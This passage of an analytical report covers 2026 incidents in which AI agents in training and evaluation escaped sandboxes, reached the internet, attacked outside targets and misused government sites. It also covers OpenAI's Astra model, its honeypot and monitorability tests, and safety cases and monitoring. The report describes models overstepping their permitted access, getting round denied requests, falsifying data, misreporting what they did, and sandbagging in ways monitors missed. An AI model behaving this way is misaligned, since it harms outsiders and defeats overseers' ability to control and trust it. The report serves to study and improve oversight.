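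| Anthropic's cyber evaluations | April to July | Three organizations | Test environments with live internet access by mistake | At least three months for the earliest |

Anthropic's review also gives a rare estimate of how often such incidents happen. It found them in six of 141,006 runs, and four of those six affected the same organization (figures quoted in Willison 2026). That is about one run in 23,500. If runs were independent and incidents occurred at that rate, a developer that tried out its test environment with 10,000 runs would have about a 65 percent chance of seeing no incident.

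Anthropic acted quickly once it knew what to look for, informing the three organizations on July 27 and the public on July 30. But the earliest incident had gone unnoticed since April, and Anthropic found it only because a competitor's accident had prompted a search. The number of known incidents therefore depends on which companies have searched their logs.

### Anthropic's summer pauses

In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had also paused, for several weeks, its higher-risk RL environments, where models practice tasks. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also reports a temporary halt in training, stronger security protocols, and organizational changes.

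Anthropic's safety framework, which has no threshold for cyberattacks, did not require any of this. The company's argument against stopping on its own did not apply, because repairing test environments protects outsiders regardless of what other companies do. OpenAI also paused some of its training that summer.

### Bad engineering or a problem of scale

Security specialists can reasonably see these incidents as familiar. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the main lessons of the Hugging Face attack, isolating anything that runs code and monitoring credentials and automated accounts, are "older than the headline." It says the attacker used known techniques with new speed and autonomy.

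Much of the evidence points to errors that a competent security team could correct. Anthropic's incidents began with a misunderstanding about a network connection. OpenAI gave many of its workloads the same credential, left its monitors off, and restarted its evaluations before it understood what had gone wrong. Staff also had chances to intervene in late May, on June 27 and on July 5.

The more worrying interpretation is that a system this large will always contain errors and capable models will find them. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. After staff closed the routes they knew about, the agents found another within about a day of the evaluations resuming. OpenAI says that human error and unrelated changes often open new gaps, and that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure every task can be solved as intended.

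OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as an outlier that came from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But the report's chronology suggests the combination was less rare, because the same three things had come together in training on May 12, when an agent that couldn't get a file kept trying and asked the others for help. CyberScoop also emphasizes that the behavior emerged more than two months before the break-in, and that OpenAI considered it as much a failure of alignment as of security. Wijk and colleagues add that other companies' agents have also built improvised message boards.

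Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one.

The reports suggest that, at this scale, a developer should expect some sandbox flaws to remain and some agents to find them, so it cannot base its case for continuing on a perfect sandbox. They do not show that agents will inevitably be able to exploit a flaw for weeks. Staff had seen the activity that led to the July attack and could have stopped it, and better monitoring with clear authority to end a run would probably have kept the attack much smaller.

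Neither report shows that OpenAI's new controls would work on the next model. METR has proposed that investigators of such incidents trace the behavior to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. This could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators in August had six days, and neither task was within the scope of their investigation.

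The attack also raised the question of whether OpenAI already had a Critical model. Without human direction, the agents had found unknown flaws and attacked what OpenAI called hardened production environments. That is close to OpenAI's definition of Critical for cybersecurity, but the definition refers to a single model and many systems. In this case, hundreds of agents mainly attacked one company. On July 28, OpenAI said it would take its findings to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee after completing its review. The first model it judged to be Critical was a different one, Astra.

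## The first model above the Critical threshold, August and September 2026

OpenAI tested Astra, its next flagship model, for a few days while still repairing its research systems after the attack on Hugging Face. On the night of August 6, it concluded from these tests and from experts' assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It announced this and stricter controls on the model the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Help Net Security noted that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had told the US administration it planned to delay the release. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber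 concerns.

On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned RL run. It restarted that run on August 28, declared Astra Critical on September 1, and began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

### What Astra could do

The strongest evidence for the September finding came from OpenAI's security experts. They gave Astra a goal, ordinary research tools and the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, then supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts realized that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked it to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also produced a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours, according to the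 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Astra also scored 100 percent on a benchmark of known browser flaws, but OpenAI thinks some of them may have been in the model's training data. In one task, the model failed with the flaw it was given but succeeded with another it had memorized.

Results from outside OpenAI were more mixed. Irregular, which had also helped run Anthropic's cyber evaluations, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to hardened targets, so a company that wanted to keep its model classified as High could have cited that last result.

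Later evidence supports OpenAI's decision. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that Astra had taken control of its target in a hardened, simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol had failed every time. AISI had given the models an objective but no plan. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution, including that the network had no human defenders and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

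The most relevant result for containment may come from Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test of whether a model can break software similar to what the company uses to handle untrusted code and files. Astra broke 10 of 22 targets, and Sol broke one. OpenAI says its security does not depend on this software, because containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines surround it. The result still means a developer training Astra should expect the first layer of a sandbox to fail sometimes.

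### What stopped, what continued and what waited

OpenAI's announcements describe several different restrictions, which ended at different times.

| Work | What OpenAI did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using internet-capable tools in research clusters | Stopped it right after the July incident | Resumed it case by case under new controls |
| RL training of the latest models meant for release | Stopped it for two weeks after the incident | Continued with smaller runs under stricter controls |
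| Astra work that did not meet the new controls | Stopped it from August 7 | Still had a "significant number" of workloads on pause on August 18 |
| Astra work that met the new controls | Let it continue, with monitoring of all tool use | Kept these conditions in place |
| The largest RL run, for a future version of Astra | Held it back | Restarted it on August 28 |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Held them back | Was still holding them back on September 1 |
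| Astra's public release | Delayed it | Began it on September 3 |

OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the July incident, so it might well have paused this training even if Astra had tested below Critical. The finding about Astra led to extra restrictions, including the strictest level of security for any work with the model.

The amount of time lost on the largest run is unclear. OpenAI called the run "planned" in August but said in September that it had "restarted" it, so the company may have interrupted a run already under way or only started one late. The length of the release delay is also unknown because OpenAI had not announced a release date.

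OpenAI said the new security standards had imposed great costs and delays on its frontier research. But eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that product work, most deployment and most research continued.

### Whether this was the promised halt

OpenAI's rule required it to halt development until it had specified Critical safeguards. Whether the company complied depends on when the rule took effect and what "halt" means.

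OpenAI usually applies the rule when it cannot rule out that a model has reached the Critical threshold, so the rule would have taken effect on August 7. But that day OpenAI applied it to each piece of Astra work separately rather than to the whole model, and paused only the work that fell short of its new controls.

There is a good argument for this approach. A well-isolated training job is much less dangerous than a badly isolated one, and a complete halt would also have stopped research on making Astra safer. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved jobs to the new environments.

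OpenAI was still writing the requirements while some Astra development continued. On August 18, it reported that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the preceding weeks and would also revise the framework. On a strict reading, all Astra development should have stopped on August 7 and resumed only when the requirements were complete. OpenAI decides which reading applies, and its conduct fits a looser one.

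OpenAI has also explained its approval of the release more fully than its approval of the training. For the release, it published a summary of its Safeguards Report. When it announced on September 1 that it had restarted the large run four days earlier, it said only that the new safety and security requirements were in place. It had planned to learn from smaller runs first, but the announcement included no results from them.

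In OpenAI's hypothetical example from 2023, a forecast alone was enough to stop a training run. In June 2025, the company announced new biology safeguards as its models approached the High threshold. OpenAI presented its response to Astra as the same principle, but this time it was responding to tests of abilities the model had already gained in training.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows when Astra crossed the threshold. Some of the training that gave it these abilities must have happened before August 7, when the company announced monitoring for every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. But on July 19, a model from the same family regained administrator access to one of the company's systems.

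### OpenAI's case for going ahead

On September 3, OpenAI argued in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra respects limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that monitoring provides a second layer of protection. It also restricted what customers could do with the released model. Under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a demonstration attack, compared with 92 percent for users with special access for defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that the limits will also block some legitimate security work.

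During training, OpenAI relies instead on isolation, monitoring and the model's own behavior. The main evidence on behavior comes from a test that OpenAI designed after the July incident. Staff took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a honeypot in the systems around each one. A honeypot is a tempting target that a well-behaved model should leave alone, however often it fails at its real task.

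With cyber safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the planted targets in 56 percent of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI later ran a slightly updated version of the test, in which Sol's rate was 59.6 percent and Astra's was again zero.

This is good evidence of an improvement. Astra is the better hacker of the two, and OpenAI says reaching the honeypot was about as hard as solving one of the easier ExploitGym tasks, so Astra presumably could have done it. OpenAI also says it built no honeypot training tasks to target this test. It did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions elsewhere in training, and the test shows that the effect carried over to at least one new situation.

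Astra also did better than Sol in other tests. In tasks similar to those of July, Sol speculated about contacting other agents in 43 percent of a sample of runs, compared with under 4 percent for Astra. Messages between agents were the reason the July attack grew so large. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding sessions with both models. Its monitor flagged serious misbehavior 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra.

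In another test, Astra faced barriers such as denied requests for access and tried to get around them in 19 percent of runs, down from 64 percent for Sol. These were mostly low-stakes situations, but a model in training meets obstacles constantly.

### Less misbehavior, or less visible misbehavior

OpenAI also reported that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra tends to write shorter reasoning that leaves out evidence a monitor would need, and it can control that reasoning much better. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol. AISI found that Astra could also solve much harder mathematics problems than Sol without writing any reasoning, with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol.

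When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a programming test and hide the fact, the first layer of its production monitoring caught only 2.1 percent of cases. The company concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably." Because OpenAI told the model to deceive, the result is little evidence of how often Astra would do so on its own. But it weakens any finding that Astra is below some other threshold, such as OpenAI's decision to place it below High for AI self-improvement, which was partly based on test scores.

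OpenAI argues that Astra's better behavior outweighs the loss of visibility, but much of the evidence for the better behavior depends on visibility. The monitor raised 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol based on the models' written reasoning, and a model that writes less down could receive fewer flags without behaving any better.

If Astra and Sol misbehaved equally often, those counts would mean that the monitor detected Astra's misbehavior only 47 percent as often as Sol's. Lower detection seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, because some serious misbehavior is obvious from a model's actions. When OpenAI ordered Astra to attack the honeypot, a monitor that could see its actions as well as its reasoning caught every successful attack. But lower detection could still explain part of the apparent improvement.

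OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned. It did not specify the limit.

### A British test with the opposite ranking

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that pre-release Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, attacked out-of-scope targets in 29.2 percent of runs in AISI's simulations. The rate was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI published these results on September 28, more than three weeks after Astra's release began. OpenAI's system card had already included a preliminary result of 60 attacks in 499 runs, so the company knew of the behavior before AISI published.

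Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's test and worse in AISI's. Both tests gave the model a very hard hacking task and a chance to attack something else, but they differed in several ways.

| | OpenAI's honeypot test | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Off-limits target | Two planted services next to the assigned task | Outside targets on a simulated internet |
| Environment | Working software in a closed setting | Tool responses written by other AI models |
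| What the headline figure counts | Attempts | Completed attacks |
| Basis for the scenario | The July incident at OpenAI | Other incidents involving attacks on outside software |

The difference in counting may explain part of the reversal. A model needs ability as well as inclination to complete a long attack, so a more capable model could score worse on AISI's measure even if it was no more inclined to attack. The difference in counting can't explain the whole reversal, because Astra attacked outside targets in one test and left the planted ones alone in the other.

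Astra may also have recognized that the situations were artificial. In AISI's test, it often considered whether the environment was simulated and sometimes identified actual inaccuracies in it. It might have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt. In OpenAI's test, it often considered whether the task was deliberately impossible, and a model that suspects a trap may behave better than usual. Awareness of being tested could make AISI's result too pessimistic and OpenAI's too optimistic. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before acting beyond their permitted limits, so a model that misbehaves only when it believes nothing is real could still do harm.

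When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the preliminary count fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. Astra often asked for permission before it acted, which Sol never did. But Astra sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply, even when it had recognized the reply as automated.

Neither test measures whether a model generally stays within bounds. Astra seems to have learned to leave nearby infrastructure alone, but it would still attack other targets. OpenAI's standard safeguards should block such attacks in its products, but developers often turn classifiers off to test a model's full ability, as OpenAI did in July.

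### What a clean test can establish

Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. Even within a single setting, a test that finds no failures is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems.

If each independent attempt fails with chance *p*, the chance of a clean record over *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen none can reject, with 95 percent confidence, every value of *p* that would make such a clean record less than 5 percent likely. The largest value that remains is the solution of

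(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the upper bound is therefore about 0.3 percent. At that rate, 100,000 attempts would produce an average of 300 failures, so the clean test doesn't rule out that many.

The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. But a tester who started out considering every rate equally likely would now expect a rate of 1/(*n* + 2), or about 100 failures in 100,000 attempts.

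Apollo Research's work on Astra shows that a small test can easily miss a rare failure. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had also run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84 percent chance of seeing no falsified data. In a second version of the task, which explained the harm that bad data would cause, Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs.

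| Trials without a failure | 95 percent upper bound on the rate | Average failures in a million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 20,000 (Apollo's second version) | 1.5 in 10,000 | 150 |
| 54,218 (OpenAI's replayed tasks, for its highest level of severity) | 5.5 in 100,000 | 55 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |

The last two rows show why more testing can't solve the problem. A developer would need three million clean trials to show that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million. At that rate, a run with a million attempts would still have a 63 percent chance of at least one failure. Getting that chance down to 1 percent would take 300 million clean trials, 300 times the number of attempts in the run, and earlier tests will usually be smaller than the run itself.

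Not every failure is a catastrophe. Apollo counted false labels in a simulated dataset, and most attempts to cross a boundary during training will fail or do no harm. The figures are a reason to plan for failures, and to judge a developer by how quickly it notices them and how well it limits their effects.

Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehavior it found substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. This was partly because it had three days for its tests, and partly because Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6 percent of samples at the highest reasoning setting.

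### Why the attempts aren't independent

The formula treats each attempt as independent. But many attempts share the same model, software and network, so a thousand trials may contain much less information than a thousand independent ones would.

OpenAI's honeypot test used two planted services. If Astra's behavior depended entirely on the kind of service it encountered, 1,000 runs of the test would amount to two independent trials, and two clean trials give an upper bound of about 78 percent. The truth is probably far from this extreme case, but AISI's result shows that a different kind of target can change Astra's behavior a great deal.

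Shared weaknesses can also make failures rarer but larger. Suppose one training run in a thousand has a hidden flaw, and a model in such a run exploits it in one attempt in a thousand. The average failure rate is one in a million. If failures were independent, a run of a million attempts would have a 63 percent chance of at least one breach. Because all attempts in a run share the flaw, the chance is only about 0.1 percent, but a run with the flaw would have around a thousand breaches on average. Testing in a separate environment without the flaw would not reveal it.

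The same problem affects layers of protection. Three safeguards that each miss one dangerous action in a hundred will together miss one in a million if they fail independently. If a single weakness defeats all three in one case out of 10,000, the combined failure rate is about a hundred times higher. OpenAI's safeguards share a weakness of this kind. Monitors that read a model's reasoning all become less reliable if the model writes less of it down, and OpenAI found that Astra wrote substantially less after learning that such a monitor was in use.

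Training breaks the assumption of independence in another way, because the model changes between the first attempt and the last. Suppose a test correctly shows that a checkpoint fails once in ten million attempts. If that rate stays constant, a run of a million attempts has about a 10 percent chance of a failure. If the rate doubles every 100,000 attempts, the developer can expect about ten failures, half of them in the last tenth of the run. Training can also lower the rate, as OpenAI's penalties for cheating seem to have done for Astra. A test at the start can't show which of these will happen.

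Astra's ability to control its written reasoning grew during its RL training, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models and could not yet fully explain. A monitor that worked well at the start of training might therefore have worked less well by the end, even if nobody had changed it. The large run that OpenAI restarted on August 28 was for a later version of Astra than the one it released the following week, so even perfect results for the released version would have been for a different model from the one in training.

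## The second training stop and the new conditions for training, September to November 2026

On September 20, 2026, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, a research model in training reached the live internet despite the controls the company had added in August. According to OpenAI's incident report, quoted in Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the model's task was to find information about the author of a blog post from clues, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to question a public chatbot. After a test question worked, it sent 18 more, of which 14 contained clues from the task and four asked for ways to get wider access to the web.

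OpenAI called the access limited and said it had contained the incident, which was far smaller than the July attack. But the company had approved the run on the false assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. It had also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

An alert soon reached a human reviewer, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, which left staff confused about whether it should have stopped at all. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. That was about five times as long as the August procedures allowed, based on the account in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

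OpenAI decided not to resume training this model, even though the scoring had correctly penalized what it did. A penalty makes a behavior less likely in later attempts but can't prevent the first, so correct scoring can't replace limits on what a model can access during training.

### Which event led to the wider stop

OpenAI first stopped only the affected run. It later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any other use of them with tools. It announced this on Friday, September 25.

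Press accounts differ on the reason for the pause. In an Associated Press report, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) connected it with incidents from the summer. A few hours before announcing the pause, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case they found developer keys for Department of Education data, although they gathered only public information. In another they took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this.

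OpenAI's own report links the pause to the separate event of September 20, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) points out. This explanation is better supported because, before resuming work, OpenAI had to confirm that the network gap was closed and test its systems further. Neither condition would have done much about agents that misused government websites they were allowed to visit. The Associated Press account shows that the two announcements came close together, and public pressure may have affected the timing.

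The length of the stop also depends on which stop is meant. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning (RL) and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore began on September 20, the date of the incident. If the wider pause began only when OpenAI announced it, it lasted six days. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2, which is probably a mistake, since it would make the interval 29 days. OpenAI described the restart in a post on October 23, about three weeks later.

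### What OpenAI found during the pause

OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software it used and mistakes in how it had set up its own services. They used these to escape sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate across barriers meant to keep them apart. OpenAI patched the software, tightened network security and informed the affected programs' maintainers.

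OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This finding does not rule out routes that take effort or routes that agents could use in plain view. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company had also hardened and tested its research environments before it resumed training in August. A second search a few weeks later still found serious weaknesses.

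Comparing separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain, which is hard to judge from the number repaired. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and a second, working independently, finds 15, five of which the first team also found. The second team has found a quarter of the flaws that the first team found. If it found about a quarter of all the flaws, there are about 60 in total (20 × 15 ÷ 5). The teams have found 30 between them, so about 30 remain.

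Even that estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Both teams tend to find the easy ones and miss the hard ones, so their lists overlap more and the estimated total is smaller. A later model may also find flaws that were too hard for the agents that searched.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, while training was still on hold, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the newspaper's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said that, compared with GPT-6 Astra, the model was less honest with users about what it had and had not done and more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

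OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models whose training it had paused. It dropped the model's release but still hoped to use the same base model for further RL runs and future versions of GPT-6. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business. In November, OpenAI cited the model as an example of how it holds back a release when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

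The decision rested on how the model behaved, not on a capability threshold. Good results for one version of a model are also weak evidence about the next. GPT-6 Astra had stayed within its limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI had relied on that improvement when it released the model. The next version lost some of the improvement within a month. OpenAI caught the change before release, but a model that ignores limits can do damage during training.

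### Training without the live internet

In November, OpenAI said that the responsible approach for now was to train frontier models without live internet access. It based this on the state of alignment research, its monitoring and the security of the internet.

Enforcement matters more than a ban on internet access, because the model involved in the September incident was already supposed to be offline. OpenAI added blocking controls at two independent layers and, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, limited web requests to approved sites. It also has teams of its strongest models continuously attack the system, trying to reach the internet and to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from, which was how the July attack had grown so large.

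Offline training postpones some of the risk until OpenAI's staff begin using the model. They can then give it access to the live web, where it will encounter real websites and services that the stored copy could only imitate. A model that behaved well offline may behave differently there.

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal deployment, and another before external release. Each review covers both the model and the safeguards for the next stage. The company says its internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and its board's safety committee may oversee them, but it does not promise that either body will examine every decision.

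These reviews help most with danger that begins when a model gets more access. They help less with danger that develops within a stage, because a model can cross the Critical threshold in the middle of a training run, as Astra evidently did, without coming up for review. During a run, OpenAI relies on what it calls stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, and on a safety case for the run.

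### How a safety case works

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and aviation, railways and other industries later took them up. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four parts of a safety case. The first is a claim that the system meets some objective, such as keeping a risk below a stated figure. The second is an argument, which breaks this claim into smaller ones that together imply it. The third is evidence for each smaller claim. The fourth is the setting in which the case holds, including the version of the system, its safeguards, who can use it and for how long. If any part of this setting changes enough, the developer needs a new case.

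A developer who follows a checklist still has to explain why doing so would make the system safe. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise. OpenAI and Anthropic had applied the same cautious rule when they could not rule out that a model had crossed a capability threshold.

OpenAI's account of the September run gives an example. The claim was presumably that the run would not harm anyone outside the company. The argument was that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The evidence would have been tests of the network and the monitors, and the setting was that model in that training environment. The detection worked on September 20, but detection prevents harm only if someone then stops the run. OpenAI's published summary of the case mentions no assumption about how quickly someone would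 stop it, and that speed turned out to be the weakest part of the response.

Buhl and colleagues distinguish several arguments a developer might make in a safety case. The simplest is that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. A company that has declared a model Critical for cybersecurity can no longer use this argument for cyberattacks. It has to make the harder argument that its safeguards work, or that the model will not use its abilities to do harm. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

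### OpenAI's guidelines and why it calls them an aspiration

On September 29, OpenAI published guidelines that call for developers to prepare a safety case before each frontier RL run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the case should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers should clean up tasks that reward cheating, penalize models that exploit their environments, and set limits on evaluation awareness beyond which a run cannot go ahead. They should also store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter. After analyzing whether it is safe, developers would test containment with checkpoints from the frontier run itself, which would at least test the barriers against the model they are meant to contain.

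IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, should review each case, and that any of them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of a run should answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this should count in their performance reviews. Developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for example to train or score other models, so they can remove its influence.

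Individual vetoes are a real restraint, because one doubtful manager can stop a run that the others want. But these managers all work for the company that wants the run. Buhl and colleagues write that an independent third party typically reviews a safety case, but OpenAI's guidelines give no outsider a veto.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor valve fails from decades of results at similar reactors, while a developer training a new model has results mainly from older models. Those results can quickly go out of date, as GPT-6.1 Astra showed.

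High confidence is also hard to reach when an argument depends on many claims. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 99 percent sure of each, it can be only about 90 percent sure that all ten are true (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). To be 99.99 percent sure of all ten, it would need to be about 99.999 percent sure of each. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative case has a still stricter objective, an annual chance below one in ten million of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Arguments with independent layers of protection can support higher confidence, because harm then requires several claims to be false together. But testing can easily miss rare failures, so a clean test record for a new model doesn't support confidence close to these figures.

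### The academic criticism

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argued in March 2026 that AI researchers had borrowed the name of the safety case without enough of the method. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases mostly appear when a model is finished, and are based on tests having found nothing wrong. In established industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin designing a system and keep revising it until the system is retired. On their account, an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and bird-strike tests are only one part of the argument for its safety.

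They also criticize the arguments themselves. In one published example, the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no explanation of why those results justify it. Without that explanation, a reviewer can't tell, for example, whether the tests included the kind of attack that matters. They warn more broadly of "paper safety", in which the document becomes a formality that confirms a decision already made.

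Feakins and colleagues want to keep safety cases and improve them. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the July attack, had gone further, arguing that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

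OpenAI's approach partly addresses the complaint about timing, because its cases apply to training and require a decision before a run begins. But the guidelines cover only RL, not pretraining or deployment. Feakins and colleagues object to this kind of division because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. For instance, pretraining data helps determine which dangerous abilities a model already has when RL begins.

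The September incident is evidence both for and against safety cases. OpenAI's safety case depended on a false assumption, as a critic of paper safety might have expected. But OpenAI had written the assumption down, so it had a clear reason to stop when the assumption proved false. In June, by contrast, responders knew that agents were misusing a shared service and let the evaluation continue. A safety case may be more useful for stating in advance what would prove it wrong than for showing that a run is safe.

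### Response times and costs

All the figures OpenAI has published about how fast it can respond are its own, and they have different kinds of support.

| Figure | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, then another 30 | Time to issue an alert, then time to clear it or pause the work | Targets set in August |
| Within 15 minutes | From the September breach to the alert | A real incident |
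| 3 minutes | From that alert to the start of human review | The same incident |
| About 2.5 hours | From acknowledgment of the alert to the manual stop | The same incident |
| About 30 minutes | From the agents' escape in July to an alert | A replay of recorded activity with the new monitoring |
| 35 seconds | From a decision to stop to the end of the model's output | OpenAI's figure for its new control system |
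| About 20 percent | Monitoring's use of computing power, relative to the activity it covers | An estimate |

Of these results, the replay reported by Business Today makes OpenAI's monitoring look best, but OpenAI had improved the monitoring with the replayed attack in mind. The September result is better evidence because the incident was new and the alert came during the run. However, it is a single incident, and nobody can time the response to a breach that no monitor detected.

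OpenAI responded to the slow shutdown with Control Room. According to IT之家, the company built it into the systems that run its models, so a stop no longer depends on a mechanism in each research job. This addresses a fault that showed in September, when an automatic stop failed, but it does not make staff decide any faster.

Under the September 29 guidelines, a run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. This rule would not have stopped the September run, because somebody acknowledged the alert promptly. A rule that paused the run before anyone investigated the alert would have stopped it, but false alarms would then interrupt training more often.

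The 20 percent estimate applies to inference, the computing a model does when it produces output, and Help Net Security notes that the overhead varies. An RL run also uses computing power to adjust the weights, so monitoring adds less than 20 percent to the run's total. If inference takes up 60 percent of a run's computing, monitoring all of it adds 12 percent. An 11-day stop every three months would take up about 12 percent of the time. Monitoring on this scale is expensive but affordable for a company that expects to have to "hit pause" again.

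### Four outside assessors

Almost all the evidence so far comes from OpenAI. On November 16, the company announced agreements giving four organizations internal access to examine its models and safeguards. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to the staff responsible, depending on the needs of each assessment. OpenAI presented the agreements partly as a way to meet its commitments under a voluntary White House accord.

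| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring records and approved staff |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run | Access and resources to be agreed with OpenAI |
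| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo has published the most detail. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A serious safety case for a training run would need claims of this kind, and Apollo can report that the evidence for one of them is inadequate.

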